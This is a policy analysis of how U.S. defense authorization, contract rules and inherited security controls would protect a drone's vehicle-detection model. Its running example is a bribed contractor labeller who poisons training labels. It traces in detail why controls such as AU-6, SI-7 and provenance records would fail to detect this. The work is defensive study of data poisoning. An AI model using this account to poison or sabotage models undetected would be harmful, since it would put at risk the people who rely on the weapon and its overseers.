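The public model is even harder to check. A pipeline for ordinary code lists outside components and checks them against databases of known flaws. Under the September instruction's tests for third-party components, the laboratory could name the model's publisher, confirm that its copy matched the published file and consider foreign influence. It could say little about the model's dependencies, because these include images that the publisher may never have disclosed. Records of where the data came from might help, but the pipeline cannot create them for work done elsewhere.

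### Disconnected weapons

The best-known continuous authorizations cover software in data centers or the cloud, where staff can monitor a system at all hours and replace it in minutes. A drone may spend weeks in a container or in a place with no reliable communications link, so its operators could not meet the memorandum's first two competencies as they are ordinarily understood.

Former insiders disagree about how much continuous authorization matters. Chris Usserman of the security firm Infoblox, who once worked on Air Force cyber operations, told AFCEA that it should apply to new platforms from the planning stage, but that extending it to older equipment would depend on funding. Bryon Kroger, who helped found Kessel Run, argues in *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage* (2026) that embedded weapon software needs frequent releases most of all, because a late patch leaves a known vulnerability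 that the enemy can exploit. His company, Rise8, has a commercial interest in the question.

Congress is funding a demonstration, set up by the 2026 defense act, of near-real-time monitoring on weapon platforms. The House bill would add at least three more platforms and extend the work to September 2028. That timetable suggests that monitoring in flight is still experimental.

The objection is much weaker for the training side. The laboratory's cluster is rented cloud computing, where people have the most experience with continuous authorization. An official could monitor the pipeline constantly, authorize the aircraft in the ordinary way, and let the ground station collect each drone's logs when it lands. New detectors would reach the crews in batches. This division seems workable, and the monitoring would cover the places where an attacker would have to operate to poison the model, except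 the labelling contractor.

Kroger's case for speed applies less well to machine learning. He argues that officials should accept a new build with 90 vulnerabilities if the fielded one has 100, since refusing it leaves users worse off. A laboratory can count known software flaws but not the ways a detector might fail, so a new version that performs better on average may be worse at detecting the one type of truck an enemy cares about. Kroger's comparison would have to cover each vehicle type, and it would still miss any situation absent from the tests.

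### A sound pipeline and bad data

The more serious problem is that a perfectly secure pipeline will still process bad data. The detector in the bribed labeller example could pass every check on images, scripts, logs and signatures, and crews would receive it faster than under the ordinary process. Automated gates may also make people less suspicious. Michael Smith of DigiCert, a security company, told AFCEA that leaders always promise an end to checklists, but that assessing controls one by one tends to bring them back.

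Supporters have a good argument that this approach speeds recovery. The Navy command's Rachel Bondi told Federal News Network that the measures she cares about are how fast defenders can act on an intruder, get the intruder out and return to normal. A pipeline that records which images went into which version helps with the last of these. If investigators caught the labeller, the laboratory could list every detector trained on that person's work within hours, send crews an older version and retrain without the suspect labels. Under the usual arrangement, the laboratory might not know which aircraft to ground.

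Recovery cannot start until someone discovers the sabotage. The pipeline's monitoring looks for intruders, so it may miss a labeller who is authorized and delivers files on time through the proper channel. The gate can hold a strange batch, but only the contractor can say who labelled it, whether a colleague checked the work and whether anyone had offered the labeller money.

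## The view that suppliers should be bound by contract and provenance records

On this view, the weapon's authorization boundary can stay narrow as long as contracts require everyone who builds part of the model, including the labelling company, to meet set security terms and hand over records of where the data, code and weights came from. The authorizing official would read the labelling company's records instead of inspecting the company or accepting the risk of its computers. The government could penalize the company if the records turned out to be false.

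Makers of aircraft parts already keep records that trace a turbine blade to a particular batch of metal, and no one proposes to authorize the foundry. Contract terms would also cover the labelling service, which is outside the authorization boundary under both a reviewed ATO and an authorized pipeline.

### What a provenance record would contain

For the example drone, the organizations involved would build up a provenance record in stages:

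1. The intelligence agency lists each image it releases and computes a hash for it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The labelling company adds each label, the person who chose it, the time, and any later correction.
3. The laboratory adds the exact versions of the public model, the dataset and the training scripts, with the settings and machines it used for the run.
4. The laboratory computes a hash of the finished weights, adds it to the record, and signs the whole with a cryptographic key.

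The program office could then confirm that the file on the aircraft came from a particular training run, and that the run used the labels the company delivered. If someone swapped a batch of images on the way to the training cluster, the hashes would no longer match. These records are useful for detecting changes made between one organization and the next, but they can't be used to check whether a label was right when the labeller entered it.

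Suppliers seem willing to provide similar records for ordinary software. The Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary*, a digest of companies' answers about software security, reports "overwhelming willingness" to provide software bills of materials. The companies also complained that they had no consistent way to attest to their practices and that opaque supply chains made the work harder. A training record would be more demanding because it has to account for images and people as well as software components.

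### Section 1513 and the companies it covers

Congress put much of this view into section 1513 of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, gives the full text. The Secretary of Defense must develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for "covered" AI. The secretary must then require contractors to follow it by amending the department's purchasing rules in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), or by similar action.

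The definition of covered AI is much broader than an authorization boundary. It includes any AI or machine learning system that the department acquires, plus "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle", such as source code, weights, details of the methods and algorithms, development data, and the software used to evaluate the system's trustworthiness. For the example drone, the labelled images and the training scripts would count, although neither is on the aircraft.

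The framework must address insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft, among other risks. Security must be proportional to the danger that theft of the technology or tampering with it would pose. A set of public images used to train a weapon would deserve protection under that test, although the inspector general's auditors had found laboratories reasoning that such data did not need it.

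However, Congress did not mention provenance in section 1513 or order suppliers to hand over records. The department could address poisoning by requiring labelling records, or it could ask for little more than stronger passwords.

The duties fall on a "covered entity", meaning an organization that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under a contract or other agreement with the department. This definition applies unevenly to the example drone.

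| Element | Would section 1513 put duties on its owner or supplier? |
|---|---|
| Archived sensor imagery | Probably not, because a government agency owns it |
| Labelling service | Probably, because labels are data used in development |
| Pretrained public model | No, because the publisher has no contract for it |
| Rented cloud training cluster | Yes for the provider, as a host, but not for the government laboratory |
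| Stored model versions | No, because the laboratory is part of the department |
| Test environment | No, because the test center is part of the department |
| Ground station | Only if the aircraft maker deploys or hosts the model there |
| Computer on the aircraft | Only if the aircraft maker deploys or hosts the model there |

Contract terms therefore do not cover much of this drone's development, because the government runs it. They would matter more if the aircraft maker had trained the detector in its own cloud account, where the cluster might have no DoD authorization. Even then, the duties apply only to work that a company does under an agreement with the department, and the aircraft maker could argue that it finished training before it had one. Subcontractors have no direct agreement with the department, so the new rules would also have to make prime contractors pass the terms down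 to them.

Other clauses could weaken the framework for weapons. The department has to tailor its requirements narrowly and weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. It must also give priority to the most capable AI systems, and a vehicle detector is small compared with large commercial models. The strictest tier, with protection similar to that of national security systems, will probably apply to the companies that build those large models.

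Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, counts the section among its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. However, *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the section requires a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The contractor certification program that the framework is supposed to extend began with the defense act for fiscal year 2020, and the department finalized it in autumn 2025. At the same pace, AI suppliers would face binding terms in about 2031.

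### Section 1512 and its deadlines

Section 1512 complements section 1513 because it applies to the department itself, including the laboratory and the test center. The policy it calls for must cover attacks that hide harmful code in saved model files and must set standards for auditing and monitoring AI systems against unauthorized manipulation. The U.S. Congress also ordered a review of the department's current AI security practices, with a report to the two Armed Services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in those practices and assess the risk from models developed by companies in hostile countries.

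The policy was due in mid-June. Neither it nor the report appears to have become public by early December 2026. The department may still have met both deadlines, since Congress did not require publication and the committees might keep a list of security gaps to themselves. However, the department's software instruction, signed on 31 August, cites documents as recent as 29 July but still cites the advisory guide of July 2025 for AI cybersecurity. It would probably have cited a binding policy if one had been issued in June.

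The Congressional Research Service lists data poisoning and the duty to build on existing frameworks under section 1512. The statute places both in section 1513, which, unlike section 1512, has no deadline. Readers who rely on summaries may therefore think the law sets a deadline for them.

### What CMMC and SP 800-171 protect

Congress told the department to implement the section 1513 framework as an extension of its existing frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). For companies that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, CMMC's requirements come from NIST's SP 800-171. The revision now in use has 110 requirements.

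NIST wrote SP 800-171 to protect the confidentiality of controlled unclassified information on computers outside the government. Confidentiality means keeping the wrong people from reading something, while integrity means keeping them from changing it. Keeping an intruder out of a labelling company's network protects both, because the intruder can neither copy the images nor alter their labels. It does not stop a bribed labeller who already has an account from altering labels. SP 800-171 does not require a second person to check each label, so a company could earn a perfect score without doing so.

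Secrecy also determines which companies the rules cover. If the laboratory sent out public photographs of trucks for labelling, the labelling company might hold no controlled information and need only basic safeguards, even though its labels would shape the detector just as much.

Current reforms could widen this gap. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports a House hearing on 18 November 2026 at which Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, asked the department to "aim the bar at the information that matters". He said the department's own task force had concluded that clearer marking of controlled information could do the most to reduce the number of companies that bear the cost. This is sensible for protecting secrets, but it could exempt companies that supply training images that don't need to be kept secret.

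On 13 July the department also suspended CMMC Phase II, which was due in November and would have required many contractors to pass an independent assessment before they could win a contract, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). Companies must still follow SP 800-171, score themselves, and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

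Many contractors are continuing their CMMC work despite the Phase 2 pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a Redspin survey in which 78.2 percent of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it from an outside assessor. Redspin employs certified assessors, so it has an interest in the result. Among prime contractors, 23.3 percent were relaxing their requirements for subcontractors and 39.5 percent had not decided.

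Suppliers' reports of their own compliance can be inaccurate. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) covers a November settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The Justice Department alleged that from January 2018 to October 2024 the companies claimed payment while knowing they had not met the cybersecurity terms in their contracts. The alleged failures included lacking required security plans and submitting inaccurate assessments. Supporters of contract terms can cite the case as evidence that the government enforces them even when it alleges no break-in. But the alleged conduct lasted more than six years, long enough for a laboratory to train and field many versions of a detector.

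### NIST's overlays for AI

A contract clause on AI security has to refer to a list of controls, and NIST is writing one. The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS).

In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) proposed an overview and four further volumes. The first of the four covers organizations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts instead of generating text. A vehicle detector falls into this category. The volume's two worked examples are software that predicts when machines will need repair and software that screens job applicants. The volume that matters most for suppliers, "Security Controls for AI Developers", comes later in the series. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

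NIST's outline assumes that an organization has rated its AI system as moderate impact and already has the moderate baseline of controls in place, so the overlay lists only what AI adds. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and said it would revisit it. The assumption fits weapons badly. Weapons programs rate their systems under CNSSI 1253 and might well rate a targeting model's integrity as high. The labelling company could instead lack some of the assumed controls, because it starts from SP 800-171, which leaves out parts of the moderate baseline that do not concern confidentiality.

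The proposed additions include SR-4, which covers provenance, and CM-4(1), which covers the analysis of changes in a separate test environment. Both would still help the example drone's official if a contract or security plan cited the overlay.

NIST planned to publish the first two drafts for comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. NIST updated the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October, but the page lists nothing newer than the January outline. The update mainly announced the project's new name, Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after an executive order of 29 September directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The drafts therefore appear to be late, and contracting officers do not yet have a finished NIST overlay for AI to cite.

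### Whether the software instruction covers a weapon's model

*Accelerated Mission Software*, the instruction that took effect in September 2026, comes closer to a binding rule on records. It requires machine-readable evidence for all software that runs on Department of War systems, showing what components the software contains and how it was built. The build process must be secure, automated and observable, and must produce provenance, which the department defines as a verifiable history of the software's origin and build. This evidence goes into the risk management process, including Assess Only, the route that models take.

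If a trained model counts as software, the example drone's official should receive a record of the training run, but the department's definition makes it doubtful that a model does count. The department defines software as computer programs made up of instructions, together with recorded information, such as source code and algorithms, that would allow someone to produce the program. The definition does not mention weights or training data. An official could argue that the detector's weights are part of a program, since the program cannot find a vehicle without them, and that the training images are information needed to produce it. But a laboratory in a hurry could argue that weights are just numbers and supply records only for the code that runs them.

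The instruction's separate rule on AI, which requires a record of the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software", is less likely to help, because the vehicle detector neither writes nor tests software. The rule sits in a part on AI in software development, where most of the other paragraphs concern code that AI tools write. It most naturally means that a programmer who uses an AI assistant to write the laboratory's training scripts must record which assistant and which version.

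The department more likely meant the narrow reading, but a wider one is possible. The stated purpose is to make "AI-driven components" traceable, and the neighbouring rule on performance benchmarks applies to every "AI-enabled capability", which would include the detector. The wider reading depends on the doubtful definition of weights as software, under which the training images are datasets that the laboratory used to generate software.

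An earlier draft of the instruction may have gone further than the final version. The Department of War's guide to AI workflows describes a draft that introduced an "AI Bill of Materials", a record covering AI models and training data. The final instruction's list of abbreviations does not include the term. The department may have deliberately narrowed the requirement or only dropped the term.

Another gap is that the instruction exempts software developed with money for research, advanced technology and prototypes until it moves into acquisition or operational use. The example drone's laboratory would probably train its early detectors with such money. The duty to keep records might then begin after training, when nobody could work out who had labelled which image unless someone had chosen to record it.

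### Contract terms that already ask about training

The department has shown that it can ask suppliers how they made a model. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes procurement guidance meant to keep large language models' answers factual and ideologically neutral. Depending on the use and risk, officials may ask for information about training, evaluations and safeguards. The terms extend to subcontractors, and the department treats noncompliance as a breach of a material contract requirement. The guidance does not cover vehicle detectors or sabotage, but the same form of clause would work for labels.

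Civilian agencies have considered similar terms. In February, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a clause that would impose disclosure duties and security protocols on AI suppliers, according to Password Protected's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026).

A bipartisan Senate bill would require the department's largest AI suppliers to report on insider threats, supply chain security and the prevention of tampering with models. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would apply to a company with AI contracts worth at least $100 million if the company, or the developer of the model it uses, had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years. The company would have to report sabotage or manipulation of its models and recertify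 its information every 90 days. A labelling company would fall far below both thresholds. The bill went to committee in September.

### Accurate records of poisoned data

The record in the example could be complete and truthful, and the detector would still miss the truck. The bribed employee marked the image at the recorded time, the company delivered it unchanged, and the laboratory trained on that same file, so every hash matches.

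Supporters can reply that a record of who did what makes other checks much more effective. Suppose the bribed employee labelled 30,000 of the 300,000 images in the earlier batch, including all 3,000 sabotaged ones, and the contract requires a second person to label one in ten of each employee's images independently. If honest labellers get 2 percent of images wrong, two of them will disagree on about 4 percent, so an honest employee with the same workload would have about 120 disagreements in 3,000 images. The bribed employee would have about 400, and most of the excess would involve one type of truck. Without names attached, the few sabotaged images in the government's random sample would not have identified the employee.

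The contract guards against false labels from a bribed employee because it requires a second labeller as well as a record. It fails if both labellers take bribes, or if the employee knows which images a colleague will see. An attacker could also spread the false labels thinly across many employees, though that means bribing more people.

The other difficulty is that the company writes its own record. A firm that wanted to hide a problem could attribute the false labels to someone else or invent the second check. A signature would not prevent this, because the firm would be signing its own false statement. The government would need a right to inspect, but GAO has found that programs often left far more basic security terms out of their contracts.

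### Public models have no contract behind them

The laboratory starts with a model it downloaded for free. The model's publisher agreed to no security terms and does not have to provide a record of the images used to train it. Section 1513 does not apply, because a publisher without an agreement with the department is not a covered entity.

Some publishers do sell to the department. The Vanguard USA mentions agreements in May 2026 with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But a contract for a chatbot service gives the company duties regarding the chatbot, and probably none regarding a free vision model it released two years earlier.

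The laboratory could still refuse some models. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1532 of the 2026 defense act bars the department from using AI systems from companies such as DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for some purposes. For open-source components, the September instruction calls for a review of who controls the project, how it examines contributions, and whether its releases are signed. These checks would steer the laboratory away from an anonymous upload, but they would not show whether a respectable publisher had unknowingly collected poisoned images from the web.

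Strict supporters would have the laboratory either use a starting model that comes with a contract and a provenance record or train one from scratch. Training from scratch takes many more images and much more computing, and the resulting model may be worse at recognizing vehicles. Buying a documented model seems more practical, but the department would have to find a company willing to disclose its training data. In section 6601, Congress also ordered the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. Publishers without a contract could follow that guidance but would not have to.

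### The cost to small suppliers

The department suspended the certification phase because of cost. Its chief information officer wrote that the program placed "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on contractors, especially small ones. According to Holland & Knight, the Small Business Administration estimated that the program affected more than 100,000 small businesses and would cost an individual business close to $600,000. Lattie's company received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems that would keep it from passing.

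Higher costs can also reduce the number of suppliers. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a manufacturer in Georgia, told the House hearing that specialized suppliers that cannot meet the rules may leave defense work. If only two or three labelling companies could afford the terms, an attacker would have fewer companies in which to find someone to bribe.

These figures describe the cost of securing a whole company's network, and a rule on training data could require less. Labelling software can usually record who marked each image, and marking a tenth of the images twice adds about a tenth to the labour. A small company could afford that more easily than a certified network. The Coalition for Government Procurement reports that the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 includes grants to help small businesses meet the certification's second level. If the provision survives, the grants would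 cover some of the network cost.

Lattie and another witness, Dave Dimlich of the reseller SD3IT, proposed that suppliers work inside secure online environments instead of building their own. This suits labelling especially well because the work needs only a screen and a login. The company's staff would mark the images on the laboratory's system, and the images would never leave it. The laboratory's logs would show who had marked what, so the company could no longer rewrite its own record. But the laboratory's authorizing official would have to accept a contractor's employees as daily users of a system that helps to build a weapon.

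## What inherited controls leave unassessed

If the laboratory's official accepted the labelling company's staff as users, the official who signs for the drone would rely on that acceptance. The four views differ on how much that reliance is worth, but each leaves some controls to someone else.

What an official can learn from an inherited control depends on what the provider's assessors tested, when they tested it, and what use they had in mind.

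### Who tests what in a rented cloud

The department has detailed rules for dividing the assessment of cloud services such as the drone's rented training cluster. The provider first obtains a FedRAMP authorization, for which an outside assessment company tests its controls. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) explains that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) then reviews the results for military use and can require up to 47 more controls, depending on the sensitivity of the data. Because the resulting provisional authorization does not cover all of the risk to a customer's mission, the customer's official must read the provider's assessment reports and list of unfixed weaknesses before granting an ATO, but does not have to repeat the tests.

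The provider's share depends on what it rents out. With bare infrastructure, it runs the servers, storage and network, and the customer manages the operating systems, applications and data. With a platform service, the provider also runs databases and development tools. With finished software such as e-mail, the customer manages little more than its accounts and data. The laboratory rents infrastructure, so the provider's assessors check the locks on the data center and the separation between customers, but they never open an image. The provider is not responsible for the correctness of the customer's data in any of the three arrangements.

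According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Reciprocity Playbook* (2024), a guide to reusing other organizations' assessments, customers of clouds that hold sensitive data can use the provider's package in the department's authorization database. The provider's security plan and a table of requirements show which controls the customer inherits, which it shares with the provider, and which it must meet alone.

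Another layer often sits between the cloud and the customer. Carroll describes government platforms such as the Air Force's Platform One and the Navy's Black Pearl, where a program can install its software in an environment that assessors have already examined. The platform provides logging, log-in services, patching and network protection, and inherits other controls from the cloud beneath it. An official who authorizes an application on such a platform may therefore rely on a test that the cloud provider's assessors carried out without knowing about the program.

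### What 80 percent of the controls means

According to Carroll, shared services can automatically satisfy more than 80 percent of the required controls for applications designed specifically to run on one of these platforms. This is a general figure, not a count from named programs.

Suppose the laboratory builds its labelling and training software for such a platform, and its package lists 350 controls. The platform provides 280 of them (80 percent), but 50 of those are hybrid, meaning that the platform provides only part of the control. The laboratory then has work to do on those 50 and on the 70 that the platform does not provide, a total of 120 controls, or about a third of the package. Staff who assume that inherited controls need no further work would miss the 50 hybrid controls.

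Reporting a percentage of controls also gives every control equal weight. The data center's fire protection counts as much as the review of its logs, although only the log review has any bearing on a poisoned detector.

The drone would inherit far fewer controls, because a platform's log-in service and monitoring staff cannot reach an aircraft that is out of contact. Carroll notes that systems at the tactical edge, such as drone swarms, do not appear to fit the present shared services. The aircraft and ground station might inherit the protection of a base's fence and part of its network, but the program office would have to meet most of the other controls itself. The training side would therefore probably inherit the most controls, and the weapon's authorizing official sees that side least.

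### Tracing one labeller's account through seven controls

Suppose the contractor's staff label the images on the laboratory's system, where the inherited controls have the best chance of working. Over 60 working days, one employee labels 30,000 images in a batch of 300,000. The employee reopens 3,000 pictures of one military truck and changes their labels to a civilian vehicle, which alters 1 percent of the batch. The employee uses a genuine account during normal hours, and the software lets labellers correct their own work. The laboratory trains a new detector on the batch and sends it to the drones.

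Seven controls in NIST's catalogue bear on this event. Some would appear in the laboratory's package and some in the weapon's.

| Control | What the assessor checks | Whose assessor | Would it reveal the changed labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Someone approved each account, and staff remove accounts that people no longer need | Platform's and laboratory's | No, because the account is approved and current |
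| AC-6, least privilege | Each account can do only what its holder's work requires | Laboratory's | No, because the work is to choose labels |
| AU-6, review of audit records | Staff review the logs for unusual activity and report it | Platform's and laboratory's | Only if they review label changes as well as log-ins |
| SI-7, integrity | Tools detect unauthorized changes to software and information | Laboratory's for the images, weapon's for the model file | No, because the labeller had authority to make the change |
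| SA-9, external services | The contractor has security duties, and the laboratory monitors them | Laboratory's | Only if the duties include a check on accuracy |
| CA-3, information exchange | An agreement covers the link between the laboratory and the ground station | Weapon's | No, because the agreement concerns the link |
| SR-4, provenance | Records trace the model and its data to their sources | Laboratory's, and perhaps the weapon's | No, though the records would help to identify the account later |

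All seven controls would pass. The assessors would not be careless in passing them, since each control does what NIST wrote it to do.

AU-6 is the control most likely to catch the employee. An honest labeller who handles 500 images a day and corrects 2 percent of them makes about 10 corrections. The bribed employee makes those 10 and another 50, so a reviewer who compared labellers would see one with six times the usual number. But each organization decides what activity counts as unusual under AU-6, and security staff more often look for failed log-ins or connections at odd hours. An assessor checks whether the staff carry out the reviews they planned, so if nobody planned to count label changes, the control passes without that count.

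The official who authorizes the drone would see even less than the table suggests. The weapon's authorization package might contain the CA-3 agreement, an integrity check on the model file, and a provenance record. For the other controls, the official would rely on the laboratory's ATO. If the contractor instead worked on its own network, as in the original arrangement, AC-2, AC-6 and AU-6 would no longer fall under the RMF, and the company would follow the similar requirements in SP 800-171.

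This example also counts against the critics of inheritance. If the weapon's own assessor tested the same controls at the laboratory, they would pass again. Moving the boundary would mean that a different person examined the same records, and that person would catch the employee only by asking a question the controls do not require.

### Access to data and the content of data

AC-2, AC-6 and SI-7 cover who may access information and whether anyone has changed it without permission. When the laboratory inherits protection for its stored images, the inherited assessment addresses only those two questions. Judging whether a picture shows a military truck takes people who know trucks, and no provider in the chain employs them for that purpose.

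NIST's catalogue includes a control, SI-10, on the validity of what people enter into a system. Under SI-10, the labelling software might reject a blank label or a vehicle type that is not on the list. It would accept "civilian vehicle", which is on the list, even if that label were wrong.

An official could add a requirement about content, such as the second labeller or the government recheck described earlier. The laboratory would have to do that work itself, because no cloud or platform offers it as a shared service. It would also have to divide its attention between the new requirement and the 120 controls that already need its work.

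### Controls that each side leaves to the other

AU-6 is a hybrid control in this example. The platform's staff review the platform's own logs, which record log-ins and network traffic. The labelling software writes a separate log of label changes, which the platform's staff would not see unless the laboratory sent it to them. The laboratory's package might list AU-6 as inherited, while the platform's plan leaves application logs to the customer. Both entries could be honest, but nobody would be reviewing the log of label changes.

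In principle, the playbook covers this by requiring an organization that receives a system to establish its inheritance for hybrid controls and supply evidence that it has done its own part. In practice, Carroll found, officials have to work through another organization's package by hand, which is especially difficult when responsibility is shared. An assessor could deal with much of the problem by asking for a named person on each side of every hybrid control. The laboratory would need 50 pairs of names, which would be tedious to collect but would take only days.

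### Assessments that go out of date

Inherited test results can be old by the time an official relies on them. Suppose assessors test the cloud in January, the platform's team copies the results into its package in April, and the laboratory copies them from that package in September. If the drone's authorizing official signs the following March, the tests are 14 months old and have passed through two other packages. In Carroll's account of a drone swarm program, the program manager uploads the cloud provider's assessments by hand, and the uploaded copies do not update when the provider is reassessed.

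The playbook requires an organization that shares a system to report changes and newly found weaknesses to the organizations that use it, and to give them at least six months' notice before a reauthorization. This should work well between two organizations with a written agreement, but in a longer chain each organization has to pass the information on. The drone's official probably has no agreement with the cloud provider, and would depend on the laboratory to decide whether a weakness in the cloud mattered to a weapon.

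The labelling accounts change faster than any of these documents. A company may replace half its labellers between assessments. AC-2 requires someone to keep the list of accounts up to date, but the weapon's package would record only that the laboratory had a working procedure on the day of the visit.

### Providers assessed for less sensitive work

DoD sorts cloud services by impact level, which depends largely on how much harm disclosing the data would cause. Level 2 covers public information and some other low-sensitivity data, and DoD accepts a FedRAMP authorization for it. Level 5 covers unclassified national security systems, with high ratings for confidentiality and integrity.

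If the laboratory trained the detector on public photographs, its official could reasonably choose a Level 2 cloud, which the playbook matches to moderate confidentiality, integrity and availability. The drone might have a high integrity rating, because a corrupted model could lead its crew to attack the wrong vehicle. Both ratings would be correct because they describe different things, the photographs and the weapon. But the weapon's official would be relying on protection that assessors had tested for moderate harm.

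According to Carroll, most programs avoid the problem by securing their development environments to Level 5 as a precaution. However, the administrator in the 2020 audit who thought open-source data needed no protection would have had no reason to do so. A higher level would make it harder for an outsider to steal a labeller's account, but it would not stop a labeller who had been bribed.

### Controls left until a unit receives the weapon

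Type authorization, in which one decision covers many identical copies, also leaves a gap when the weapon is fielded. In the U.S. Army's *Amplifying Guidance for Type Authorization under Army Risk Management Framework* (2024), the service's chief information officer tells assessors to evaluate the controls of the common version but not those that depend on the site, such as controls involving local staff or the surrounding network. The receiving units must provide those controls, and the Army evaluates them later, during continuous monitoring.

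This is reasonable because an assessor cannot visit bases that have not yet received the system. But if the Army bought the example drone, the official would sign before anyone had checked who could use the ground station at a particular airstrip. A crew that shared one password could load an outdated detector, and nobody could tell who had done it. The Army's chief information officer concedes in the memo that organizations carry out type authorizations "inconsistently and incompletely", and promises later policy to standardize how they learn which controls they must provide.

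The guidance gives officials one firm remedy. They must state in the ATO that any security-relevant departure from the authorized version violates the ATO, and the organization that made the change must then obtain its own authorization. A shared password might count as such a departure, but someone would have to report it.

### Officials who did not read the provider's documents

All these gaps are smaller when the official reads the provider's documents. The DoD Inspector General examined five cloud systems from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. All five used properly authorized services at the right impact level, but none of their officials had reviewed all the required documents on the provider's risks. All five officials believed the FedRAMP and DoD authorizations were enough.

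The officials gave different explanations. The Army official did not know about the requirement. The Navy official relied on scans of the Navy's own system, which could not find weaknesses in the provider's system. One Air Force official reported reading the documents before the first ATO, but could not show this and had not read the later monitoring reports. The cloud services had significant unfixed weaknesses. The published report does not disclose how many, but some could have let an attacker bypass the log-in process or change a system's settings.

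One of the five systems was Cloud One, a shared environment that hosts software for other Air Force programs. An official who had not read the cloud provider's documentation was therefore passing controls on to others, who may have assumed that someone had read it.

The auditors did not pick the five systems at random, and none was a weapon. They suspected a wider problem but could not measure it. Defense CIOs bitterly contested some of the findings, according to the technology news site The Stack, but the Army and Navy agreed to reevaluate their systems' authorizations. The Air Force promised to update its guidance but did not say whether it would do the same. The DoD Inspector General (2023) lists the recommendation to the Air Force as open on its page for the audit.

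Reading the documents would not always have been enough to assess an inherited control. In 2025 ProPublica, an investigative news organization, obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted to DISA that February for its government cloud. Microsoft employed engineers in China to help maintain the department's systems, under the supervision of cleared American "digital escorts". The 125-page plan, which DISA accepted, mentioned the escorts about two-thirds of the way through and described them as accompanying "non-screened personnel", but it did not mention China or foreign engineers.

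Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the practice. John Sherman, a former DoD chief information officer, blamed the failure on "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". The assessment by Kratos, which Microsoft had hired and paid as FedRAMP's rules allow, did not settle the matter. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted, which Kratos "vehemently" denied.

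After the reports, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work. The department banned the practice and, according to ProPublica, now requires cloud providers to log who escorted whom, the foreign worker's country, and the commands that person ran. Officials had overlooked the risk, though the case involved no known sabotage. Any program that inherited controls from that cloud also inherited the risk, and the program's official had no document that would have revealed it.

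ProPublica reports that the Justice Department has indicted a former Accenture employee, alleging that she deliberately misled agencies about how well a cloud platform met FedRAMP's standards. She has pleaded not guilty. The government has not charged Accenture, which said it had brought the matter forward itself.

### The Army memorandum on Next Generation Command and Control

A secure platform can also host software that nobody has assessed. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is an Army system that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology chief who served as the prototype's authorizing official, said in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk".

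According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), Chiulli found that any authorized user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. The system also hosted applications from other companies that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessing. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that Chiulli also criticized a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

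The companies and the Army played down the findings. Anduril called them "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said in an interview that the Army and the companies had fixed many issues within days or weeks, and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*).

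Palantir's reply may well be true, and it illustrates the problem with inheritance. A platform without known flaws could provide most of an application's controls on paper while the application's own code had 25 serious flaws, and an official could not learn about those flaws from the platform's good record. Chiulli's complaints about access and logging fall under AC-6 and AU-6, which are also among the controls that protect the labels in the drone example.

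The case is a limited guide to weapons. NGC2 was an early prototype of a command network, and the public accounts do not describe its training data or identify which controls its applications inherited. No one reported a break-in. The case can also be read as a success, because an authorizing official looked inside the system and documented its problems, which the builders then began to fix.

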